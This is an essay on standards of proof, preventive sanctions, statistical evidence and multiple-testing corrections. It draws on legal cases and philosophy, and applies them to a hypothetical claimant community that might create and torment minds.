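Ross (2023), in *Criminal Proof*, rejects this result for criminal trials because it could make murder easier to prove than petty theft. Ross would demand stronger evidence where the punishment is harsher, but would never accept weaker evidence on the grounds that the accused might be dangerous. A conviction licenses others to blame the person convicted, and blaming someone requires believing they did it. Parents who are told only that one of two children drew on the wall don't give each child half the blame. Learning how dangerous an offence is gives us a reason to check the evidence again, but it doesn't make a doubtful accusation more believable.

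Juries may already do part of what Ross recommends. In a study of more than 200,000 historical English cases, Anna Bindler and Randi Hjalmarsson found that juries convicted more often once the death penalty and transportation no longer applied. But Ross concedes that the earlier juries may have been protesting against the punishments rather than demanding stronger evidence.

Ross allows people to take precautions on evidence too weak for blame, such as keeping their distance from someone who faces a serious but unproved allegation. Excluding K would be a precaution, so by this reasoning the threshold for it can be low. But at 30% the others could honestly announce only that K is too risky to admit, not that K is abhorrent.

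### Serious allegations in civil courts

Civil courts have also considered whether a serious allegation needs stronger proof. In *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938), a husband sought a divorce for adultery, and the High Court of Australia had to decide how strong his proof must be. Justice Owen Dixon thought the criminal standard did not apply, but he held that whether a court should be satisfied depends on how serious the allegation is, how unlikely it is, and how grave the consequences are.

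The consequences of the decision affect the costs of error and therefore the threshold of proof, while the unlikelihood of the charge affects only the starting probability. A judge who also raised the threshold because the charge was unusual would count its rarity twice.

English courts sometimes spoke of a heightened civil standard for serious allegations, until the House of Lords rejected the idea in *Re B* (2008). A girl had accused her stepfather of sexual abuse, and the trial judge could not decide whether it had happened. The Lords held that there is only one civil standard, more likely than not, however serious the allegation or its consequences. Courts can still consider how unlikely an allegation is, but Lady Hale warned against assuming that serious events are always unlikely. In her example, an animal seen in Regent's Park is more likely to be a dog than a lion, unless it is next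 to the lions' enclosure at the zoo and the door is open.

Lord Hoffmann added, in a passage Ross quotes, that the law "operates a binary system" in which a fact either happened or did not. That rule covers past facts, but to take a child into care because of future harm, an English court only needs to find a real possibility of harm that it cannot sensibly ignore, given how grave the harm would be. It must base that forecast on facts proved to the ordinary standard. K's judges could adopt the same division, with a fixed standard for what K teaches and has done and a variable one for what it might do.

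### Comparing exclusion with a milder measure

Suppose the others could give K its galaxies but ban it from creating minds without the consent of an outside body. If K is harmless, the ban loses 5 units of value and full exclusion loses 100. If K is abhorrent, the ban prevents 80 units of harm and full exclusion prevents 100. These figures are relative to admitting K unconditionally.

| | Cost if K is harmless | Harm averted if K is abhorrent | Threshold |
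|---|---|---|---|
| The ban instead of free admission | 5 | 80 | 6% |
| Exclusion instead of free admission | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Exclusion instead of the ban | 95 | 20 | 83% |

The last row is the second row minus the first. Once the ban is available, exclusion adds 95 units of cost for only 20 units of benefit, so its threshold is 95/(95 + 20), or about 83%. The next table gives the expected gain from each measure.

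| Probability that K is abhorrent | The ban | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20.5 | −40 |
| 60% | 46 | 20 |
| 90% | 71.5 | 80 |

At 30%, the ban is the best option. At 60%, judges who compared exclusion only with free admission would exclude K and gain 20 units, although the ban would have gained 46. The detention law in *Salerno* requires a similar comparison, between detention and release on conditions.

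The comparison can reverse an earlier verdict. If the harms from an abhorrent K are ten times as large, exclusion averts 1,000 units and the cost ratio is one to ten. Considered alone, exclusion then has a threshold of 9%, and the judges should exclude K. But if the ban averts 800 of those units, the threshold for going further than the ban is 95/(95 + 200), or about 32%, and K would narrowly get its galaxies, subject to the ban.

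All this depends on whether anyone can enforce the ban. With the original figures, a ban that averted only 40 units would lower the threshold for exclusion from 83% to about 61%. For K, at 30%, the ban remains the best option as long as it averts more than about 12 units. A weaker ban would do more expected harm than good, and the judges should then admit K unconditionally, because 30% is below the 50% threshold for exclusion that applies without a ban.

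### Restrictions on weak evidence

A threshold of 6% should worry anyone who might become a suspect. If 5% of claimants are abhorrent, evidence need only be about 1.2 times as likely to arise when a community is abhorrent as when it is harmless to bring a claimant to 6%, so a rumour might be enough. Courts have imposed lesser sanctions on weaker proof. As Ross recounts, European courts that followed the medieval *ius commune* could order "extraordinary punishments", including exile, when they had only intermediate confidence in someone's guilt. Until late in the twentieth century, Italy had a third verdict that left an acquitted person with an official record and could justify surveillance.

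*Convicting with Reasonable Doubt* (Teichman 2017) defends matching penalties to the strength of the evidence and argues that criminal law already does so through minor offences that are easy to prove. A prosecutor who can't prove that a driver was drunk may be able to prove that there was an open bottle in the car. Someone who brings $20,000 into the United States without declaring it can be punished even if nobody can show where the money came from.

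One of Teichman's reasons is that an all-or-nothing system fails to deter people who can reliably create reasonable doubt, such as a wealthy banker whose deals are on the edge of legality. K could exploit a single threshold in the same way. If the judges' only sanction were exclusion at 50%, K could prepare its prisons without restriction by hiding enough evidence to stay at 45%.

Teichman's most serious moral concern is that a court may have to convict someone it knows to be innocent of the underlying wrong, such as a driver who has an open bottle but is plainly sober. Teichman's main answer is to let the accused show that the usual connection between the banned conduct and the wrong doesn't hold in their case. K should likewise be able to get the ban lifted by showing that it would treat the minds it created well.

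The others could also require every community to get outside consent before creating minds. They could do this without accusing anyone, and breaking the rule would be much better evidence than a rumour. Teichman similarly argues of minor offences that, as innocent people learn to avoid the suspicious conduct, those who still engage in it are more likely to be guilty.

A universal rule would do slightly more harm than it prevents on the figures above. With 5% of claimants abhorrent, it would prevent 0.05 × 80 = 4 units of harm per claimant and cause 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. But part of the ban's harm to K is the stigma of being singled out. If a universal rule removed that stigma and lowered the harm from 5 units to 4, it would cause 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 units per claimant, which is less than it prevents.

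Small restrictions can also accumulate. Twenty measures that each harm K by 5 units would together harm it as much as exclusion, and Ross notes that repeated precautions can oppress groups that people often suspect. The same comparison that favoured the ban also limits what the judges may add to it. Once the ban has averted 80 units, a second measure that harms K by 5 and averts 10 more has a threshold of 33%, so the judges may not impose it on K. This protects K only if the judges consider all the restrictions together, because separate officials who each compared their own measure with free admission could end up imposing all twenty.

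### How people read verbal standards

If each measure has its own threshold, the people who apply that threshold need to understand it. Legal systems mostly express standards of proof in phrases such as "clear and convincing evidence" or "serious reasons for considering", and there is good evidence that people interpret such phrases very differently.

Judges disagree about how high a probability even the most familiar standard, "beyond reasonable doubt", requires. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein reported a survey of the judges in his New York district. The nine who gave a number chose figures from 76% to 95%. McCauliff's larger survey of federal judges, published in 1982, found an average of about 90%, again with wide variation. The range that John Monahan and Eric Silver found among judges in 2003 for short psychiatric commitment is wider still, from 1% to 56%,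 so one judge could detain a patient with a 30% risk whom another would release.

Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton tested in 1985 whether different standards change verdicts. They gave mock jurors the same case and varied only the standard of proof, which they defined either in legal language or as a probability. Pi and colleagues report how often the jurors found for the plaintiff or the prosecution:

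| Standard | Defined in words | Defined in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 31% | 66% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 38% | 52% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 43% | 31% |

A stricter standard should produce fewer such verdicts. The numerical definitions had this effect, but the verbal ones made no statistically significant difference, and the trend was in the wrong direction. Giving jurors both definitions didn't fix this, perhaps because the verbal one came first. In a later study by Kagehiro, jurors given the wording "very likely" reached essentially the same verdicts as those given "extremely likely".

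Pi and colleagues conclude that verbal standards inherently have no measurable effect on jurors. This seems too strong, because the experiments tested only a few phrases on mock jurors, and trained judges do give different numbers for different standards. But the results are a serious problem for anyone who would rely on the wording of a standard to protect K.

### The case against numbers

Tribe, who is credited with the four-outcome formula, was also the best-known critic of using mathematics in trials. In 1971 he argued that jurors would misuse statistics and that numbers would draw their attention away from other evidence. For example, if killers were slightly more likely than other people to be left-handed, a juror might give far too much weight to the defendant's left-handedness. Tribe also feared that precise formulas would make jurors see their task as mechanical, and that asking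 them for a starting probability would undermine the presumption of innocence.

Pi and colleagues answer that statistical evidence has become common in criminal trials anyway, and that experts and opposing lawyers can correct misunderstandings. A court could also exclude statistical evidence and still state the standard of proof as a number. Jurors behave as if they have starting probabilities whether or not anyone asks about them, and discussing these openly lets a judge condemn those that rest on race or religion.

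Tribe's deeper objection was moral. A court that tells jurors to resolve every reasonable doubt in favour of the accused shows that it will not deliberately sacrifice an innocent person for the benefit of others, whereas a court that convicts at 95% announces that it accepts some such sacrifices. Pi and colleagues reply that "beyond reasonable doubt" replaced an older practice of acquitting on any doubt at all, so it has always allowed some risk of error. They add that defendants would probably put up with the indignity of a numerical standard if it improved their chances of acquittal. In the experiment, the numerical version of the criminal standard reduced convictions from 43% to 31%.

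I find this reply convincing in K's case. If the judges set the threshold for exclusion at a 9% chance of being harmful, they accept that some communities they exclude will be 91% likely to be harmless. Stating the threshold in vaguer words would not reduce that risk, but it would make the policy harder for K to challenge.

A numerical standard is useful only if the judges' own probabilities are accurate. Pi and colleagues suggest correcting for known biases. If jurors told to require 80% convict at 72%, a court that wants 80% could tell them to require about 89%. But somebody must first measure the bias, and K's judges have no past cases with known answers to measure it with. They could set an exact threshold and still not know whether claims they judged 30% likely were true 30% of the time.

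### Who should choose the number?

Peter Tillers and Jonathan Gottfried argued in 2006 that lawmakers and appeal judges should set a precise numerical standard, because they did not want individual jurors or trial judges to strike a balance wildly at odds with society's values. Jellema adds that a precise standard makes decisions more predictable, helps courts treat similar cases alike and makes mistakes easier to detect. The legal scholar Stephen Morse complained in 1982 that people applying the vague standards for psychiatric commitment each supply their own meaning, which leaves the system "essentially lawless".

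Lillquist proposed that a standard of proof should be flexible if the ideal standard varies widely from case to case and the people applying a flexible standard would not often depart widely from that ideal. It should be fixed if the ideal varies little and they would often depart widely from it. He favoured flexibility for criminal trials, partly because the legal system seems content with a vague standard. *Is Reasonable Doubt Reasonable* (2003) quotes him on this alongside Jon Newman, a federal appeals judge, who was unsettled that courts use a formula they expect to become "less clear the more we explain it". The legal system may seem content only because nobody can see which verdicts the vagueness has changed.

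For claimants, the answer to both questions is probably yes. Their possible crimes and the available restrictions differ enormously, and judges from rival communities would disagree about how to weigh them. Lillquist's test doesn't settle cases where both answers are yes, so a compromise is worth considering.

Shari Diamond and Elisabeth Stoffelmayr suggested giving jurors a range, such as 87% to 92%, and letting them choose a point within it according to the costs of error. Jellema objects that this doesn't help with preventive sanctions, where the reasonable range might run from 9% to 91%. Another possibility is to give jurors a list of factors. Under one American instruction, jurors deciding whether someone is "likely" to reoffend must consider how serious the harm would be, how certain it is, and whether intervention could prevent it. Such a list can keep out improper considerations,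 such as hostility to a social group, but it doesn't specify how much weight each factor deserves.

A third option, which Jellema also mentions, is to create several narrower standards. This suits K's judges best. Before they know which claimants will apply, they could set one number for a ban on creating minds and a much higher one for exclusion. The standard would then vary with the severity of the measure, but nobody could change it for a claimant they disliked.

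### Judges without a shared moral vocabulary

Numbers also help if the judges come from communities with different moral languages. "Reasonable doubt" is hard to translate even between human legal systems. French judges must reach an *intime conviction*, a deep personal conviction of guilt, which the French justice ministry translates into English as "beyond reasonable doubt". Judges who share no moral concepts could still agree that being 83% sure means being as sure as they should be of drawing a white ball from a bag of 83 white balls and 17 black ones.

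Even if the judges agree on a number for how sure they must be, they may disagree about what counts as abhorrent. If A calls a community abhorrent when it tortures minds, and B when it dishonours its ancestors, they could both require 83% and still be deciding different questions. They should therefore attach the number to a description of conduct. "K will create minds and keep them in pain that they try to escape" contains no moral term, and each judge can estimate its probability. The judges would still need to negotiate which descriptions to list and what number to give each, but they wouldn't have to agree on why the conduct is intolerable.

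They may also disagree about the base rate. *Reasonable Doubt and Reasonable Priors* (2025) suggests that jurors should ask whether enough doubt to acquit would remain from at least one reasonable starting point, not just from their own. The evidence about K gives a probability of about 8%, 30% or 67%, depending on whether the base rate is 1%, 5% or 20%. If all three base rates are reasonable, K would not be excluded even at a 9% threshold, because someone who started at 1% would reach only about 8%. But a judge who started at one in a million could block every exclusion, so the judges would have to agree beforehand on the lowest base rate that counts as reasonable.

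## Can a value system be excluded for the kind it belongs to?

Suppose that Community K's accusers rely only on a base rate, which treats K as one of a group. They list 20 past movements that taught a doctrine like K's and then gained power, and 18 of them committed atrocities. If the judges knew nothing more about K, they might put the chance that it would do the same at 90%.

But K did none of the things those movements did. The European Court of Justice held in *B and D* that officials may not deny someone refugee status just for belonging to a listed organisation. K only resembles the 20 movements, which is a weaker connection than membership.

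### The proof paradox

In February 1941, a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced a driver called Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car. She didn't get a clear look at the bus. Rapid Transit was the only company that ran a line on that street, so the bus more likely than not belonged to it, which seems to be all that the civil standard requires. She sued the company and lost, and the state's highest court upheld the decision in 1945, holding that mathematical chances in her favour were not enough.

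Philosophers and legal scholars have since invented simpler cases. L. Jonathan Cohen devised the gatecrashers case in 1977, and Charles Nesson devised the prison yard case in 1979. The Blue Bus case comes from Tribe. The numbers vary by author, and the first three rows below use Ross's.

| | Evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gatecrashers | A rodeo sues one of its 1,000 spectators. Only 300 paid, and nobody received a ticket. | 70% |
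| Blue Bus | A bus injures a pedestrian. The Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses on the route. | 75% |
| Prison yard | Of 100 prisoners, 99 attack a guard. Nobody can tell which one took no part. | 99% |
| Community K | Of 20 movements with a similar doctrine, 18 committed atrocities. | 90% |

Most people are reluctant to find against the spectator, the company or a prisoner on this evidence. Yet they would accept the word of an eyewitness who said the bus was blue, even if such witnesses were right only 70% of the time. This is the proof paradox. If a standard of proof is just a probability, it is hard to see why the less reliable evidence should be enough when the more reliable evidence is not.

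### What the statistics lack

Thomson (1986) discussed a version in which Red Cab operates 60% of a town's cabs. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, she proposed that individualised evidence is evidence with a plausible causal connection to the alleged fact. A witness's testimony that the cab was red has this connection if she gives it because she saw a red cab, but Red Cab's market share has no such connection to the accident. Likewise, the crimes of the 18 movements neither caused nor resulted from anything in K.

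This objection is weaker in K's case than in Red Cab's, because the record might show that the doctrine itself tends to produce atrocities. K has the same doctrine, so the cause would be present in K too. To support that claim, the accusers would have to rule out other reasons why the 18 movements turned cruel, such as a civil war that K has never had.

A second diagnosis starts from lotteries. Someone who holds one of a million tickets can't know from the odds alone that it has lost, but can learn this from a newspaper, even one that occasionally misprints the numbers. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) explains the difference by what the person would have believed if the ticket had won. The newspaper would probably have printed different numbers, while the odds would have been the same. The paper calls a belief sensitive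 if the person probably wouldn't hold it if it were false. If K were harmless, 18 of the 20 movements would still have committed atrocities, so a belief that K is dangerous is insensitive if it is based only on their record.

The philosopher Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, objects that courts can't tell whether their evidence is sensitive. A witness with a secret grudge against the Blue Bus Company may be ready to blame it whatever she sees. Her testimony is then as insensitive as the market-share evidence, but a court that doesn't know about the grudge may reasonably rely on what she says. K's judges would face the same difficulty with a defector who hated K.

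Smith proposes asking instead whether an error would need an explanation. If the witness is wrong about the bus, there must be some reason, such as a lie, a hallucination or a misleading logo. If an inference from market share picks the wrong company, no explanation is needed, because other companies own some of the buses. Smith says that the testimony gives "normic support" to the claim that the bus was blue, while the market share doesn't. He would require normic support for a conviction, as well as a high probability. Under this test, 18 cases out of 20 are not enough if K could be another exception without that needing an explanation.

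Ross replies that what needs explaining depends on what we already know. A psychologist who studies eyewitnesses may find their mistakes unsurprising. With K, knowing more could instead create a need for explanation, because a historian who understood why the doctrine had led 18 movements to atrocities would want to know what had stopped K.

The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that legal proof requires knowledge, and that to know something about a particular person we have to rule out that they are an exception to the statistics. The judges know that two of the 20 movements were exceptions, and nothing in the record shows whether K would be a third. To rule that out, they would have to examine K itself.

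### Is the reluctance a mistake?

Some philosophers think high probability is enough. In *Legal Probabilism*, Hedden and Colyvan (2019) argue that standards of proof are best understood as probabilities. David Papineau argues that our concern with knowledge leads us to reject good statistical evidence, and that we would do better without that concern. Ferdinand Schoeman suggested in 1987 that our reluctance to rely on such evidence comes from cognitive biases.

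Even Enoch and his co-authors deny that courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask us to choose between two legal systems for our children, one that convicts only on evidence that can give knowledge and one that convicts fewer innocent people. Choosing the first, they say, would be a kind of fetishism. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* repeats this charge. The charge has some force here, since the minds that K might punish would gain nothing from the quality of the judges' knowledge if it led to more mistakes.

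The reluctance also fades as statistical evidence accumulates. In one of Ross's examples, the Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. The bus left tyre marks of a brand used by 90% of blue buses and 5% of red ones, and lost a hubcap of a kind found on 96% of blue buses and 2% of red ones. If the two clues are independent, the odds that the bus was blue are 3 × 18 × 48, or 2,592 to 1. All the evidence is still statistical, but most people would hold the Blue Bus Company liable.

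DNA matches are a real example. Police sometimes find a suspect only because a sample from the crime scene matches a profile in a database, and an expert may put the chance of a coincidental match at one in ten million. Smith accepts that his standard would block a conviction based on the match alone, because a coincidental match would need no explanation. He also accepts that we could treat this as a reason to reject the standard.

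These examples are a problem for the view that statistics can never be enough. They give less support to K's accusers, whose sample of 20 movements is tiny compared with a DNA database. The 90% also depends on treating K as a random draw from movements of the same kind. Using a bus company's share of the traffic as evidence requires a similar assumption, that each bus is equally likely to crash, but there we at least know which buses to count.

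### Which kind does K belong to?

K belongs to many groups at once, and each has a different record. This is the reference class problem. Suppose the judges find the following, all invented for illustration:

| K's reference class | Members that committed atrocities | Implied probability | Verdict at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements with a similar doctrine | 18 of 20 | 90% | Exclude |
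| Religions that teach retribution | 4 of 80 | 5% | Admit |
| States with harsh penal codes | 24 of 40 | 60% | Exclude |
| Groups that renounced violence | 2 of 25 | 8% | Admit |

Every row describes K correctly. Its accusers will choose the first and its defenders the second, and neither side has to misstate a fact.

A narrower class fits K more closely but contains fewer earlier cases. If K teaches retribution and has renounced violence, the judges could look for earlier movements that did both. They might find three, one of which committed atrocities. The rate would then be 33%, but one more case would change it to 25% or 50%. If the judges added every other feature of K, the class would contain only K, and they would have no earlier cases to calculate a rate from.

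The judges could also start with one class and count K's other features as evidence. If they start with the class in which 18 of 20 movements were abhorrent, the odds that K is abhorrent are 9 to 1. If harmless movements of this kind are 21 times as likely as abhorrent ones to renounce violence, the odds fall to 3 to 7, or 30%. If the judges start with the retributive religions, at 5%, they also reach 30% if the rest of the evidence is about eight times as likely in an abhorrent community as in a harmless one. The choice of starting class therefore wouldn't matter if they weighed the other evidence correctly. But they would need further records to estimate these ratios, and they would have to choose reference classes for those too.

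The record may also be incomplete, because historians write about movements that committed massacres and may overlook those that took over a valley and governed it quietly. If they missed ten harmless movements, the true record would be 18 of 30, and the probability would be 60% instead of 90%.

If the judges followed *Reasonable Doubt and Reasonable Priors* and admitted K whenever one reasonable starting point left enough doubt, the 5% figure for retributive religions would be enough to admit it, even at a 9% threshold. This rule would protect K from accusers who pick the comparison that looks worst for it, but it would equally protect a truly dangerous community whose defenders could find one favorable class. The judges would therefore again have to agree in advance on what counts as reasonable.

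Enoch and colleagues set the reference class problem aside because it arguably affects individual evidence too. The same eyewitness may be 70% reliable when classed as an adult in daylight and 50% reliable when classed as a frightened person at a distance. Testimony from inside K would therefore still face the problem, but the dispute would be about how far to trust somebody who had seen K's plans rather than about other movements.

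### Is the doctrine evidence about K itself?

K's accusers could reply that they are relying on K's own scriptures, which praise punishment, rather than on resemblance. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.* (1980), a Michigan court held the car-rental company Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, given that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. Commentators often cite this as a verdict based on statistics. Smith disagrees, because if a truck carries the Hertz logo but belongs to somebody else, there must be some explanation. K's scriptures might be similar evidence, since there would also have to be some explanation if they praised punishment but K did not favor it.

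It works that way for what K believes. If K preached punishment for centuries without believing in it, that would certainly need explaining. Whether the doctrine also shows what K would do depends on which test we use. It passes Thomson's test, since beliefs can cause conduct. But it fails the sensitivity test, because a harmless K would have the same doctrine and not act on it. It probably also fails Smith's test, because most believers in hell never try to build one, so a believer who doesn't try needs no special explanation.

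Predicting K's conduct from its creed therefore still requires knowing how often believers act on such creeds, so the judges need the reference classes again. Instructions to K's engineers to design prisons for created minds would be much better evidence, because a harmless K would probably not have issued them. The more closely a text resembles a plan, the less the judges need to know about other movements. A scripture that commands K to build the prisons when it receives its galaxies would be stronger evidence than the creed but weaker than the instructions.

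### May a precaution rest on statistics?

Statistics can justify precautions even if they can't prove guilt. Enoch and colleagues give the example of avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a bad track record. They add that relying on statistics may not even seem suspicious in some decisions about allocating resources or preventing harm. Excluding K would be a decision about both. Ross doubts that bare statistics can usually support the belief in guilt that blame requires, but the judges could refuse K its galaxies without blaming it.

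Ross also defends using statistics in some civil cases where an injured person would otherwise be left with nothing. British workers who fell fatally ill from asbestos had often worked for several negligent employers and couldn't prove which one's fibres had caused the disease. The courts accepted statistical evidence of each employer's contribution to the risk. Ross thinks this was fair partly because all the employers had behaved equally badly, so even one that happened not to cause the disease was at fault.

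That reasoning only partly covers K. Its possible victims would be even more helpless than the workers, which favours using whatever evidence exists. But if K is harmless, it has not been negligent and shares no fault with the 18 movements. If it were excluded, its members would lose their future because of what strangers did. Some philosophers think statistical verdicts are wrong because they fail to treat people as individuals in this way. Ross answers that we may not owe such respect to a bus company. K is also an organisation, but its members have far more to lose than a bus company's shareholders, because K may be their only way to get a future in those galaxies.

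Enoch and colleagues' own objection to statistical evidence is about incentives, and it also applies to preventive decisions. It builds on Sanchirico's argument about evidence of bad character. If a court will fine every spectator because 98% of them are gatecrashers, a spectator deciding whether to pay gains almost nothing by paying. Likewise, if the judges exclude K because of the 18 movements, K has no reason to reform.

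Inspecting K might not restore the incentive. Suppose 84% of abhorrent claimants and 16% of harmless ones fail an inspection, and the threshold for exclusion is 50%.

| Probability before the inspection | If K passes | If K fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1%: admit | 22%: admit |
| 30% | 8%: admit | 69%: exclude |
| 90% | 63%: exclude | 98%: exclude |

The inspection changes the verdict only in the middle row. If the judges start from the 18 movements alone, K loses its galaxies even if it passes. Passing would help K only if the inspection were stricter, so that a harmless K was more than nine times as likely to pass as an abhorrent one.

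## What happens when the decision is made many times?

Community K would probably not be the only claimant, and its judges might want to examine it more than once. Even if a mistake is unlikely in any one case, at least one mistake can become almost certain over many cases. If judges wrongly exclude 1% of harmless claimants and their mistakes are independent, the probability that they wrongly exclude none of *n* harmless claimants is 0.99ⁿ.

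| Harmless claimants judged | Chance of at least one wrongful exclusion | Expected number of wrongful exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10 |

Hearing many claimants does not raise the risk to any one of them, which is still 1%. But if the same claimant is reviewed repeatedly, its cumulative risk of wrongful exclusion grows. Suppose that exclusion is final, but that a harmless claimant K can be reviewed again each time it is cleared. If each review has a 0.1% chance of wrongly excluding K, its probability of surviving 1,000 reviews is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its probability of surviving 10,000 is about 0.005%.

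Rubin (2024) explains in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* why statisticians should treat these two situations differently. In one example, a researcher tests whether men and women differ in their attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics, with a 5% chance of a false positive in each test. If one positive result is enough to announce a difference in attitudes to science, the chance of a false announcement is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, and the researcher needs a stricter standard for each test. If the researcher draws a separate conclusion about each subject, the risk for each conclusion is still 5%, and the researcher doesn't need a stricter standard.

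Repeated reviews of K are like the single announcement about science, because one adverse result is enough to exclude it. The same would be true if K had 20 provinces and the judges excluded all of K whenever one province failed a test. With a 5% error rate per province, they would exclude a harmless K 64% of the time.

### Do more claimants call for a stricter threshold?

Judges who hear 1,000 claimants may feel they should demand more evidence against each. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. The next table shows what happens if the judges want at most a 5% chance of even one wrongful exclusion, and their evidence has a d′ of 2.

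| Claimants | Harmless claimants excluded, at most | Abhorrent claimants excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 64% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 3% |

With 1,000 claimants, the judges would admit 97% of the abhorrent ones in order to avoid a single wrongful exclusion.

If the costs of mistakes simply add up, this is a bad trade-off. The total expected cost is the sum of the expected costs in each case, so the judges minimise it by making the best decision in every case. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% whether the judges hear one claimant or 100. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2021) points out that making more decisions will probably lead to more mistakes, but that this doesn't tell us whether to change the rule for each decision.

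In 1995, the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed the less demanding aim of limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of positive results that are false. For K's judges, this is the expected share of exclusions that are wrongful. The judges would estimate how often a harmless community would look as bad as each claimant, then rank the claimants from the lowest figure to the highest. With ten claimants and a limit of 5%, the first claimant's figure must be at most 0.5%, the second's at most 1%, the third's at most 1.5%, and so on. The judges would find the last claimant in the ranking that meets its threshold, and exclude it and every claimant ranked before it. If the three lowest figures are 0.1%, 0.8% and 1.4%, and all the others are above 10%, this method excludes three claimants, while the Bonferroni correction would exclude only the first.

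*Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) notes that which error rate matters depends on what the researcher wants to prove. The Bonferroni correction suits judges who think one wrongful exclusion would discredit the whole process. Limiting the false discovery rate suits judges who can accept some wrongful exclusions if most exclusions are right. According to Viviano and colleagues, several papers interpret such a limit as a rule for rejecting a hypothesis once it is improbable enough, which balances the costs of wrongly rejecting it and wrongly keeping it and makes sense even for a single case.

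That is close to the threshold formula, but the limit has to match the cost ratio. In the earlier example of 10,000 claimants, about 70% of exclusions were wrongful at a cost ratio of one to ten, so judges who accept that ratio cannot also insist on a limit of 5%.

Viviano and colleagues also defend corrections on the ground that people may run many tests in the hope of a lucky result. Suppose that K's neighbour takes over the galaxies of any community the judges exclude, gaining 100 units each time, and spends 5 units on each investigation. If the judges wrongly exclude 5% of harmless communities, the neighbour breaks even on average by investigating and accusing one. But if one investigation produces charges against ten harmless communities, the neighbour can expect to gain 50 units while still spending only 5. To remove the incentive, the judges would have to reduce their error rate to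 0.5%, as the Bonferroni correction requires. If every charge needed its own investigation, they could leave the rate at 5%.

Real costs usually lie between these extremes. Viviano and colleagues use data on drug trials to calculate that a 5% standard for one test should fall to 3.2% for two tests and 2.6% for three, but never below 1.4%. K's judges can apply a simpler remedy by forbidding accusers to take the galaxies of communities they accuse.

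### When the costs do not add up

The number of claimants matters much more if one abhorrent community could overrun all the others. Suppose each claimant has a 1% chance of being abhorrent, and a single abhorrent one would destroy every community the judges had admitted. If they admit *m* claimants, the expected number of surviving communities is *m* × 0.99ᵐ.

| Claimants admitted | Chance that none is abhorrent | Expected survivors |
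|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 200 | 13% | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.04 |

The judges should stop admitting claimants at about 100, even though the evidence against the next one is no stronger than the evidence against the first. A harmless claimant would add one community, but an abhorrent one would destroy all those already there. With 99 communities in place, the cost ratio is 1 to 99 and the threshold for excluding the next claimant is 1%. So in this case, having more claimants justifies excluding each one on weaker evidence.

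Isolation would help more than almost any improvement in the evidence. If the judges could place 1,000 claimants in ten regions that could never reach one another, with 100 in each, the expected number of survivors would rise from 0.04 to 366.

The harms of separate errors also can't be summed if the judges mainly want a variety of communities to survive. They might then consider losing one of a hundred similar communities a tenth as bad as losing the last one. If losing the last one would be as bad as a wrongful inclusion, the threshold for exclusion is 50% for the last community but about 9% for one of the hundred. Members of one of the hundred could reply that they would lose just as much as members of the last one.

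### Accepting each risk but not the total

Some defenders of rights refuse to add up wrongs done to different people, and many people deny that small benefits can outweigh a grave harm, no matter how many people receive them. Both positions are harder to defend when the decision is made many times.

In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) argues that two beliefs most people find plausible are inconsistent, but doesn't say which to give up. The first is that we should save one person's life rather than cure any number of other people's headaches. The second is that we may expose someone to a tiny risk of death to cure their headache. Suppose that one antidote to a poison always works but leaves the victim with a headache, while another also cures the headache but has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing. It seems fine to give one person the slightly risky antidote. But anyone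 who gives it to enough people will almost certainly let about one in every billion die while curing the others' headaches, which the first belief forbids.

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses similar cases to argue against views that let smaller harms outweigh a death only if those harms are serious enough. In one case, which Wu describes in *Aggregation and Reductio*, we walk down a corridor lined with buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives another person a ticket in a lottery whose winner dies. Pressing any one button seems harmless enough, but pressing them all means killing somebody to cure headaches.

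Wu replies that a series of permissible choices need not be permissible as a whole. Someone who finds coffee and tea hard to compare may choose tea over coffee plus a dollar on Monday, and coffee over tea plus a dollar on Tuesday. Each choice is reasonable, but the opposite choices would have provided the same two drinks and two more dollars. Even if Wu is right, this gives K's judges little help, because their record would be unacceptable without any verdict they ought to have changed. They could limit their total risk instead, but Tarsney points out that such a limit would implausibly allow one person to take a risk that another could not, only because the other had already used up a lifetime's allowance. A new panel might then be free to exclude K on evidence that an experienced panel had to ignore.

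Refusing to add up small benefits can also leave everyone worse off when the choice is repeated. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) presents the philosopher Derek Parfit's objection to giving one person an extra year of life rather than giving any number of others an extra minute each. Suppose we make this choice a million times in a population of a million, and a different person gets the year each time. Everyone gains a year, but if we had chosen the minutes every time, everyone would have gained almost two years.

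In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar tries to keep the refusal for choices between known harms while allowing long series of small risks. We plant trees beside highways because they look nice, even though a driver will eventually die by hitting one. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, offers a reason why this can be fair. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, discusses an example in which a virus threatens a million children. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About a thousand children would die with the second vaccine, but Frick favours it because it is the better prospect for every child.

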